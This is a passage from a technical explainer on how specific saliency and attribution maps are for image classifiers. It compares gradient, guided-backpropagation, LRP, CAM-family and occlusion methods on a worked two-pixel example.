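# How specific are saliency and attribution maps? Definitions, tests and differences across network layers

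## What is an attribution map, and what would make it specific?

An attribution map is a picture that marks which parts of an input mattered to one output, or to one internal unit, of a neural network. For a photograph, it is usually a heatmap laid over the photo, with strong colour on the pixels with high scores. Researchers draw these maps to check what an image classifier relies on, such as whether a network that labels a photo "dog" used the dog or the lawn behind it.

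Attribution maps go by many names. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists sensitivity map, pixel attribution map and feature relevance, among others. "Attribution map" is the general term. "Saliency map" best fits the version that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed from a gradient in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and described as "specific to a given image and class". Later work questioned how specific the maps are. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that there is also no agreement on what the maps are for.

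### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes in grids of numbers and returns one score per class. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. Most of the evidence on attribution maps comes from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose usual version has 1,000 classes.

The basic operation is convolution. A small grid of weights, the filter, slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. For a greyscale image $\xi$ and the $v$-th filter $F^{(v)}$, which holds $k$ by $k$ weights, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, write this as

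$$A^{(v)}_{i,j} = \sum_{p,q=1}^{k} \xi_{i+p-1,\,j+q-1}\; F^{(v)}_{p,q}.$$

The resulting grid $A^{(v)}$ is the filter's activation map. A layer with 64 filters has 64 channels, and each channel produces one activation map per image. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a 5 by 5 filter fits into 24 positions in each direction, so its activation map is 24 by 24. Each value in the map belongs to one unit, or neuron, and is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern.

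Two steps usually follow. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative value with zero. Max pooling divides the grid into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each, so 2 by 2 windows shrink a 24 by 24 map to 12 by 12. Both steps discard information, and what survives depends on the photo. The ReLU mask records which units were positive, and the pooling switch records which position in each window held the largest value. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that, in a network made of convolution, ReLU, max pooling and dense layers, a backward pass needs nothing else from the photo. The masks and switches are also the same whichever class is being explained, which strongly affects some attribution maps.

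A unit's receptive field is the area of the image whose pixels can affect that unit. In the example above, it is 5 by 5 pixels after the convolution and 6 by 6 after the pooling. It grows with each additional layer, and deep in a network it can cover much of the photo.

After the last convolutional layer some networks have dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. Others use global average pooling, which replaces each activation map with its mean, and then a single dense layer. Either way the outcome is one number per class, the logit $S_c$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

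$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

The gradient of a score with respect to a value in the network measures how much the score changes when that value changes slightly. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose total worth in ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. If someone invests 1,000 dollars in $x_1$ and 10 dollars in $x_2$, however, $x_1$ contributes 1,050 dollars to the final sum and $x_2$ only 100. Similarly, a pixel can have a strong effect per unit of change and still contribute little to the current score. For this reason, some methods multiply the gradient by the value itself.

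### The two choices behind every map

Making an attribution map requires choosing a target and an explained layer. The target is the class score or hidden neuron that the map is meant to explain. The explained layer is the set of values that receive attribution scores, which may be the pixels or the activations of a layer inside the network.

In the simplest case, the target is a class and the explained layer is the input. For an input $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ and a target neuron $c$, Ancona and colleagues define the task as finding the contributions $R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N]$ of each $x_i$ to the output $S_c(x)$. The map is these $N$ numbers arranged in the shape of the image. Red commonly marks pixels that raise the target's output, and blue marks pixels that lower it.

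The choice of target can affect how specific a map is to a class. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, allows the score to be either the logit or the softmax probability, and these can give very different maps. A class's probability rises when its own logit rises, but also when the other logits fall. In a classifier with only two classes, dog and cat, whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the two gradients are equal and opposite. If the map shows absolute values, as many saliency maps do, the "dog" and "cat" maps are identical, however well the network is trained. The two logits are not tied in this way, so their maps can differ.

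A target can also be a comparison. Elisha and colleagues separate the question "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" They point out that fur texture might matter for telling those two breeds apart but be irrelevant for telling a dog from a cat. A simple way to pose the comparison is to use the difference between two logits as the target. If a heatmap has no caption, the reader can't tell which of these questions it was made to answer.

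The best-known method for explaining a layer inside the network is *Grad-CAM* (Cogswell, Das and colleagues, 2016), which was designed for the last convolutional layer. In VGG, a standard family of convolutional networks, the activation maps in that layer can be as small as 14 by 14 for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid and lays it over the photo, so each cell covers a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels. This is reasonable because convolution roughly preserves where things are. But a deep unit's receptive field, the area of the photo that can affect it, is much larger than that patch, so a highlighted spot over a dog's ear does not mean that only the ear's pixels produced it.

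### Two meanings of "at an intermediate layer"

The phrase "a visualisation at an intermediate layer" is ambiguous. It may mean tracing a hidden neuron back to the pixels, or explaining a class score by the activations of a hidden layer. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of an open-source library of attribution methods, calls the first "neuron attribution" and the second "layer attribution". Grad-CAM is a layer attribution method, even though most people view its map as a picture of the input.

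Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, make layer attribution exact by splitting the network into two functions applied one after the other:

$$f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, and $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the rest. The method treats $f_{\text{pre}}$ as preprocessing and explains the output of $f_{\text{explain}}$ in terms of the activations $a = f_{\text{pre}}(x)$. In ordinary Grad-CAM, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers. For most gradient methods, $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the identity, so $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the whole network.

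Neuron attribution lives entirely in the other half. Its target is a single component $a_u$ of $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$, and the layers above play no part. The chain rule of calculus shows how the two halves fit together for gradients:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_u \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_u}\,\frac{\partial a_u}{\partial x_i}.$$

Layer attribution starts from the factor $\partial S_c / \partial a_u$, which measures how much the class score changes when hidden unit $u$ changes. Neuron attribution is the factor $\partial a_u / \partial x_i$, which measures how much unit $u$ changes when pixel $i$ changes. A saliency map over the pixels depends on both factors.

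A hidden neuron's map therefore contains no information about classes. If an engineer froze the convolutional layers and retrained the dense layers on different labels, the gradient map of a convolutional neuron would not change. A class map drawn on a late layer does contain information about classes, but it leaves out how the pixels produced the activations. Rao and colleagues say that explaining only the last part of a network is significantly easier than explaining all of it, and they object to comparing Grad-CAM on the last layer with gradients on the pixels.

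### Three senses of "specific"

We can ask at least three different questions about an attribution map of a photo with a dog on the left and a cat on the right.

Target specificity is the degree to which the map changes when a different class or neuron becomes the target. Cogswell and colleagues tested this on a photo of a dog and a cat, using the classes "boxer" and "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM map moved from one animal to the other, but guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back to the pixels, gave two nearly identical maps. A change alone proves little, because random noise would change too. A map that stays the same is also not always wrong. When Rao and colleagues placed two breeds of dog in one grid of photos, features of one dog influenced the logit of the other, so a map that marked both could be accurate.

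Input specificity is the degree to which a map marks only those parts of the input that affect the target. Suppose a photo shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and an engineer cuts every connection between the right half and the dog score. The cat then cannot affect the score, even if its fur looks like a dog's, so a map that marks the cat is wrong. Rao and colleagues built networks of this kind, with four photos in a grid and a separate classification head for each. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM marks a butterfly in a photo that has no connection to the score.

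Weight dependence is the degree to which the map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. A network with random weights can no longer tell a dog from a cat. If its map for a photo of a dog and a cat still traces both animals as neatly as before, the outlines came from the photo and the architecture, not from anything the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed while guided backpropagation did not. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data, and some looked strikingly similar.

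A method can have some of these properties and lack others. Guided backpropagation does badly on target specificity and weight dependence, but it cannot mark a pixel that has no connection to the target, because each connection multiplies the backward signal by its weight and a weight of zero stops it. Grad-CAM's map moved from the dog to the cat when the target changed, and it reacted to random weights, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlights areas that cannot affect the output. They trained a VGG-like network in which the bottom 24% of the image had no route to the output. The L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of the Grad-CAM map in that area was still about 22% of the norm for the whole map. A map spread evenly over the image would give about 49%, so Grad-CAM marked the disconnected area less than an even map would, but still far more than zero.

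The plain gradient is zero by definition wherever a small change in a pixel cannot change the score, and it passed the random-weights test. Its weakness is that it may depend little on which neuron is the target. When Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the most active neuron with a randomly chosen one, the pictures barely changed, particularly for deep layers. They judged this by eye, so their result is mainly a reason to measure the effect.

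### The same word in other places

In medicine, "specificity" has a narrower meaning. It is the share of healthy people whom a test clears, so a specific test raises few false alarms. Input specificity is the closest equivalent for maps. Among the pixels that cannot affect the target, it is the share that the map leaves blank. A test that clears everybody is perfectly specific but useless, and so is a blank map. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, it correctly blanked every pixel that could not affect the target. But it blanked 61% of the image when only 24% was unable to affect the target, so it also left out pixels that could.

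The analogy fails when we try to check the results. Doctors can often find out by other means who is healthy, but nobody has a list of the pixels that truly mattered to an ordinary trained network. Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps* treats this missing ground truth as the big problem with all such methods, and it is why researchers build networks with severed connections.

In papers on attribution maps, the term closest to target specificity is usually "class-discriminative", which is a stricter requirement. Cogswell and colleagues use it for a map that localises the category in the image. Such a map must highlight the right object, which implicitly assumes that the network used the object and not its surroundings.

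"Neuron selectivity" has two meanings. Mahendran and Vedaldi use it to describe whether a map changes when one picks another neuron. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (2017), Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues use it to describe how narrowly a neuron responds to one colour or one class. In a network called VGG-M, for example, they found a red-mushroom neuron in the fourth convolutional layer and dog-face neurons in the fifth. A dog-face neuron can be highly selective in this second sense, and its map may still look just like the map for a neighbouring neuron.

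## How are the main kinds of map computed?

Most attribution maps come from a backward pass, which sends a signal from the target back through the network, layer by layer, to the layer being explained. The methods differ in how they change the signal along the way and in whether they multiply it by the values in that layer. Occlusion instead covers part of the photo and measures the score again, without a backward pass.

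A network with two pixels is enough to compare almost all of them. The pixels are $p = (2, 1)$. Each passes through its own ReLU unit with a weight of 1, so the hidden units also have the values 2 and 1. Two logits follow:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p_1 - p_2) = 3, \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p_1 - 3p_2) = 1.$$

Near this input, $A - B = 2p_2$. Pixel 1 raises both logits equally, so only pixel 2 separates the classes. A map with good target specificity should assign pixel 2 different values for A and for B.

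### Gradient saliency

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* starts from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where the size of each weight in $w_c$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photo $I_0$ a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the gradient

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

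and a single backward pass computes all of them. A colour photo has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The saliency map keeps the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|.$$

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.5. The explained layer is the input. Each published picture averages ten maps, computed on crops and mirror images of the photo, which makes it smoother than a map from a single pass.

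In the two-pixel network, the gradient is $(2, -1)$ for A and $(2, -3)$ for B, so the saliency maps are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$. The maps correctly differ only at pixel 2. But taking the absolute value hides the direction of the effect, so pixel 2 is the brightest in B's map even though increasing it lowers B.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns excite a hidden unit. Their target was a unit in a convolutional layer, and the explained layer was the input. Their method, the DeconvNet, first runs the photo forward and sets every activation in the target's layer to zero except the target's own. It then repeats three steps for each layer until it reaches the pixels:

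1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position that the pooling switch recorded.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering convolves the result with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Zeiler and Fergus rectify because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

The deconvolutional network method is nearly the same as computing a gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* shows that its unpooling and filtering steps are exactly what the gradient does at pooling and convolutional layers, and that only the ReLU step differs.

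*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) then introduced guided backpropagation, which applies the ReLU rules of both ordinary backpropagation and the DeconvNet. The paper's network had no max pooling and therefore no pooling switches, and the DeconvNet gave no recognisable pictures for its higher layers. In guided backpropagation, the ReLU mask ties the picture to the photo, as the switches do in a DeconvNet.

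Let $X_n$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R_{n+1}$ the signal that reaches it from above on the way back. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}[X_n > 0]\\
\text{DeconvNet:}\quad & R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}[R_{n+1} > 0]\\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}[X_n > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[R_{n+1} > 0]
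\end{aligned}
$$

The gradient multiplies by the forward mask, the DeconvNet keeps positive backward signals, and guided backpropagation does both. Here is what each rule passes on when a signal of 2 or −2 arrives at a unit that was on (positive) or off for the photo:

| Rule | Unit on, signal 2 | Unit on, signal −2 | Unit off, signal 2 | Unit off, signal −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
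| DeconvNet | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the gradient uses information from the lower layers and the photo to decide what to block, while the DeconvNet uses the signal from the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues point out that only the gradient's rule yields a true derivative.

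In the two-pixel example, a signal of 1 starts at the logit for class A and reaches the hidden units as $(2, -1)$. Both units are on, so the gradient keeps both numbers. The DeconvNet and guided backpropagation delete the −1 and end with $(2, 0)$. For class B the signal arrives as $(2, -3)$, and both methods delete the −3 and end with $(2, 0)$ again. Zeiler and Fergus start from the unit's activation instead of 1, which would change A's map to $(6, 0)$, but the two maps would still look the same after the usual rescaling of colours.

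Both methods therefore draw the same map for the two classes and assign zero to pixel 2, the only pixel that separates them. Springenberg and colleagues block negative signals on purpose, because these come from neurons that lower the target's activation, and this makes the pictures sharper. But in this network the classes differ only in how much pixel 2 lowers their scores, so blocking negative signals removes that difference. Deep networks also produce similar maps for different classes, partly because their masks and switches do not depend on the target.

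A published example makes a similar point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

For any fixed $x_1 > 1$, the output falls steadily as $x_2$ rises from 0 to $x_1 - 1$. Yet DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give $x_2$ a score of zero for every input, because the signal passed back to its ReLU is always negative.

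### Multiplying the gradient by the input

To estimate what a pixel contributes to the present score, the simplest method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the product as a first-order Taylor estimate, meaning a straight-line one, of how much the score would move if someone replaced the pixel's value with zero. The method is usually applied to pixels, but it works on any layer, with activations in place of pixel values. A value of zero always gets a score of zero, so if the network receives black as 0, the black parts of a dog cannot appear in the map, even if they affected the output.

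For the two pixels, the products are $(4, -1)$ for A and $(4, -3)$ for B. They add up to the two logits, 3 and 1. The signs are also right, since pixel 2 lowers both logits, and it lowers B's more.

The sums match because this network has no biases (constants that a unit adds to its weighted sum). A ReLU network without biases is linear along the line from zero to the input, so the approximation is exact. If A had a bias of 1, its logit would be 4, but the products would still add up to 3.

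A more serious problem appears when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with $q(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This violates their sensitivity axiom, which requires that if an input and a reference point differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.

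Their own method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from the reference point to the input. They call the reference point the baseline, $x'$, and for photos they use a black image. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, software blends the black image and the photo in different proportions, computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by $x_i - x'_i$. Between 20 and 300 blends are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The resulting scores are for the input layer.

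For $q$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and recommend checking it, because a sum that is clearly off means that too few steps were used.

With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give $(4, -1)$ for A and $(4, -3)$ for B in the two-pixel network, the same as gradient times input. Changing the baseline to $(1, 1)$ changes the maps to $(2, 0)$ for A and $(1, 0)$ for B. Pixel 2 now gets zero for both classes because it has the same value at both ends of the path. These maps are also correct, but they explain why the logits differ from those of an image in which pixel 2 was already 1.

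One of the axioms, often called "dummy", bears on input specificity. It requires a score of zero for any variable that the function does not depend on, and integrated gradients satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a few such axioms single out their method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four revised sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set combines dummy and completeness with linearity (the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their maps) and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. The axioms are a good reason to prefer integrated gradients to the plain gradient, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

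Integrated gradients can also explain a hidden layer. As the blend moves from baseline to photo, the hidden activations trace a curve of their own, usually not a straight one. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses this fact to integrate along that curve:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{h_i} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{d h_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

### Sharing out the score layer by layer

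Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the score as a fixed amount and divides it among the units below. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer, so that the pixel scores again add up to the output. They define LRP by this conservation requirement, and several rules can meet it. The basic one gives each unit a share in proportion to its input. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, then unit $i$ below it, with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ik}$, receives

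$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

The relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all units above. The explained layer is normally the input.

The basic rule divides class A's relevance of 3 between the hidden units in proportion to their contributions of 4 and −1, so they receive $3 \cdot 4/3 = 4$ and $3 \cdot (-1)/3 = -1$. It divides class B's relevance of 1 in the proportion 4 to −3, which gives $(4, -3)$. These values again match those from gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input in a network whose activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, provided that the denominator includes the bias.

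When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. A common remedy, the epsilon rule, adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, matching its sign. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to microscope images of tissue, uses $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layer. With that value in the top layer of the two-pixel network, A's map would shrink to $(3, -0.75)$ and B's to $(2, -1.5)$. Their sums would be 2.25 and 0.5, so some of the relevance would be lost.

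Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection. LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. They compare $f$, defined above, with

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks agree on every input, and at $(3, 1)$ both return 1. The basic rule gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2, -1)$ for $g$. These results differ because the rule ignores the constant −1, which is in a different layer in each network. If the denominator includes the constant, both networks get $(3, -1)$. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how an implementation handles biases.

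Excitation backpropagation shares out relevance too, but only along positive weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, describe it as a random walk that starts at the target and moves down one layer at a time. From unit $i$, the walk moves to unit $j$ below with probability

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j\, w_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_k a_k\, w_{ki}^{+}}, \qquad w^{+} = \max(w, 0).$$

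A unit's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. To draw the map, Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate convolutional layer and add up the scores of all channels at each position. They don't continue to the pixels because the rule needs non-negative values, and subtracting the average colour during preprocessing can make pixels negative.

In the two-pixel network, the walk from A can only go to hidden unit 1, since the other weight is negative. The walk from B can also only go to hidden unit 1. Both maps are $(1, 0)$, for the same reason as with guided backpropagation.

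Zhang and colleagues also define a contrastive version. It adds an imaginary "not A" unit whose weights are those of A with the signs reversed, subtracts the map of "not A" from the map of A, and keeps the positive part. Here "not A" leads only to hidden unit 2, so the difference is $(1, -1)$ and the final map is $(1, 0)$. B gives the same result, because the normalisation removes the difference between −1 and −3. This example is extreme because there are only two hidden units and the walk from each output unit can reach only one of them. In a wide layer the walk can follow many positive weights, and their proportions can differ from class to class.

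### Maps drawn on the last convolutional layer

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, avoid most of the backward pass. Their class activation mapping, or CAM, needs a network in which global average pooling and a single dense layer follow the last convolutional layer. Let $a^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant factor and the bias, the logit is

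$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k\, a^k_{ij}}_{M^c_{ij}}.$$

Swapping the order of the sums gives the map as the inner sum $M^c_{ij}$, which is exactly how much each position in the last convolutional layer adds to the logit. Enlarging the map to the size of the photo, as with Grad-CAM, assumes that each position represents the pixels beneath it, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls "a huge leap of trust".

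CAM's main drawback is that it requires a specific architecture. To use it on VGG, Zhou and colleagues removed the dense layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, and continued training on ImageNet. The network's first guess was then wrong for 33.4% of photos, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, an older network, the error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. The map also explains the modified network rather than the original.

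Grad-CAM removes this requirement by replacing the weights $w^c_k$ with averaged gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues compute one weight per channel from the $Z$ positions in its activation map, then form the weighted sum and discard negative values:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k\, a^k_{ij}\Big).$$

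Grad-CAM generalises CAM, because $\alpha^c_k$ equals $w^c_k$ up to a constant in networks with the architecture that CAM requires. The target can be any differentiable output, such as a word in an image caption. Grad-CAM is normally applied to the last convolutional layer, because the maps get worse in shallower layers.

The final ReLU has a large effect. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions and checked them against ImageNet's labelled boxes. Removing the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%. They suggest that negative values tend to belong to other objects in the photo.

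To run Grad-CAM on the small example, we treat the two hidden units as two positions in one channel, with the activation map $(2, 1)$. CAM cannot be used here because each position has its own weight. For A, the gradients 2 and −1 average to 0.5, and the map is $(1, 0.5)$. For B, the gradients 2 and −3 average to −0.5, so both values in the weighted map are negative and the ReLU changes the map to $(0, 0)$.

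The two maps differ, but neither explains its logit well. A's map marks pixel 2 as supporting evidence although that pixel lowers A's logit, and B's map is blank although pixel 1 supports B. Averaging the gradients removes the information about which position had which gradient, so the activation map alone determines where the colour goes.

HiResCAM keeps that information. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and only then adds up the channels:

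$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}}\, a^k_{ij}.$$

This method applies gradient times input to the activations of a hidden layer, usually the last convolutional one. In the example, the two maps are $(4, -1)$ and $(4, -3)$. Some implementations apply a final ReLU, as Grad-CAM does, which makes both maps $(4, 0)$.

LayerCAM also weights each position separately, but it removes negative gradients before multiplying:

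$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}}\Big)\, a^k_{ij}\Big).$$

It is meant to give usable maps at earlier convolutional layers as well as at the last one. For the two positions, it returns $(4, 0)$ for both classes. This is the only possible result with a single channel once the negative gradients are removed. When there are hundreds of channels, the classes can still differ in which channels have positive gradients.

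All these maps are coarse. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photo and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The result has the resolution of the input, but it draws on two explained layers. Selvaraju and colleagues show that for the class "tiger cat" it highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. In the small example it gives $(2, 0)$ for A and $(0, 0)$ for B. Guided backpropagation gives $(2, 0)$ for both, so the whole difference comes from Grad-CAM. In real photos too, the coarse map selects the region, and the fine lines inside it come from guided backpropagation, which barely depends on the class.

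### Occlusion

Occlusion tests the network directly. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photo and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A large drop means the covered area mattered. In one photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's first guess became "tennis ball".

Written as a score, the method subtracts the result for the covered photo from the original one:

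$$O_c(u) = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with the patch around } u \text{ covered}).$$

The explained layer is always the input, but the target can be anything the network computes. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activation of a single channel in the fifth layer. In a photo with several objects, the most active channel responded to human faces, while the class probability depended on the dog.

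Covering each pixel in turn with 0 gives scores of $(3, -1)$ for A and $(1, -3)$ for B. Pixel 2 gets the same scores as with gradient times input. Pixel 1 gets 3 for A and 1 for B, instead of 4 for both, because the ReLU keeps each logit from falling below 0 when pixel 1 is covered.

The result depends on the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The method is also slow. A map with one patch position for every pixel of a 224 by 224 photo takes more than 50,000 forward passes, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

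A more basic worry is that a photo with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that changing pixels in general may lower the score simply because the resulting image is unnatural. Occlusion measures how the grey square changes the output, which may differ from how the object's absence would change it.

### One computation behind several methods

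Several of these formulas combine a gradient with an activation. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) shows that these formulas are variants of one computation with two steps, "extract" and "aggregate".

A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient for each weight is a sum with one term per position. The extraction step keeps these terms separate, which gives each position a vector or matrix measuring how much that position would change the weights in a training step. The aggregation step turns each vector or matrix into a single number, and these numbers form the map.

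Rebuffi and colleagues apply this at any point in the network by imagining an extra layer there that copies its input. The layer might add a bias of 0 to every channel, or multiply every channel by a scale of 1. It changes nothing, but one can still compute how training would adjust its parameters. Let $g_u$ be the vector of gradients at position $u$ and $x_u$ the vector of activations, each with one entry per channel. For a bias, the contribution of position $u$ is $g_u$. For a scale, it is $g_u \odot x_u$, the product taken channel by channel. For a convolution with 1 by 1 filters, it is the matrix $g_u x_u^\top$, which contains the product of every gradient with every activation at that position.

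Different choices in the two steps then lead to different methods. Rebuffi and colleagues write the scheme for the training loss, but the algebra is the same for a logit, and the last two columns apply it to the two-pixel network:

| Imagined layer | Aggregation | Score at each position | Method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Largest absolute value | $\max_k \lvert g_k\rvert$ | Gradient saliency | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
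| Scale | Sum | $\sum_k g_k x_k$ | Gradient times input | (4, −1) | (4, −3) |
| 1 by 1 convolution | Norm | $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$ | NormGrad | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Scale | Drop negatives, then norm | $\lVert (g \odot x)_+\rVert$ | Selective NormGrad | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

Rebuffi and colleagues derived two new methods from the scheme, NormGrad and a selective variant. To check that the imagined layer does not distort the maps, they computed NormGrad maps from real convolutional layers in two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Over 50,000 ImageNet photos, the mean correlation between the maps from real and imagined layers ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the layer.

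The selective variant discards negative products so that the map mainly shows evidence for the chosen class. In the two-pixel network, the classes differ only in a negative product, so discarding it makes their maps identical. Dropping negative values can therefore make a map more or less specific, depending on which values differ between the classes.

Grad-CAM fits the scheme only if global average pooling follows the explained layer. The gradient of a channel is then the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing, and Grad-CAM amounts to a scale layer, a sum and a final ReLU. Apart from that ReLU, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree up to a constant factor in this case. In a network with several dense layers, such as the standard VGG, the gradient varies from position to position, so the three methods produce different maps.

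The scheme leaves out methods that alter the backward pass, such as DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation. LRP is a borderline case. With its basic rule and the biases included, it equals gradient times input and belongs in the second row of the table. Rebuffi and colleagues note that another variant of LRP uses the same rule as excitation backpropagation, so readers can't tell from the label "LRP" alone which computation produced a heatmap.

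## Does the map change when a different class is chosen?

To measure target specificity, researchers can use the same photo and network to compute one map for "boxer" and another for "tiger cat", then measure how similar the maps are. If the maps are nearly identical, neither can explain why the network scored one class higher than the other.

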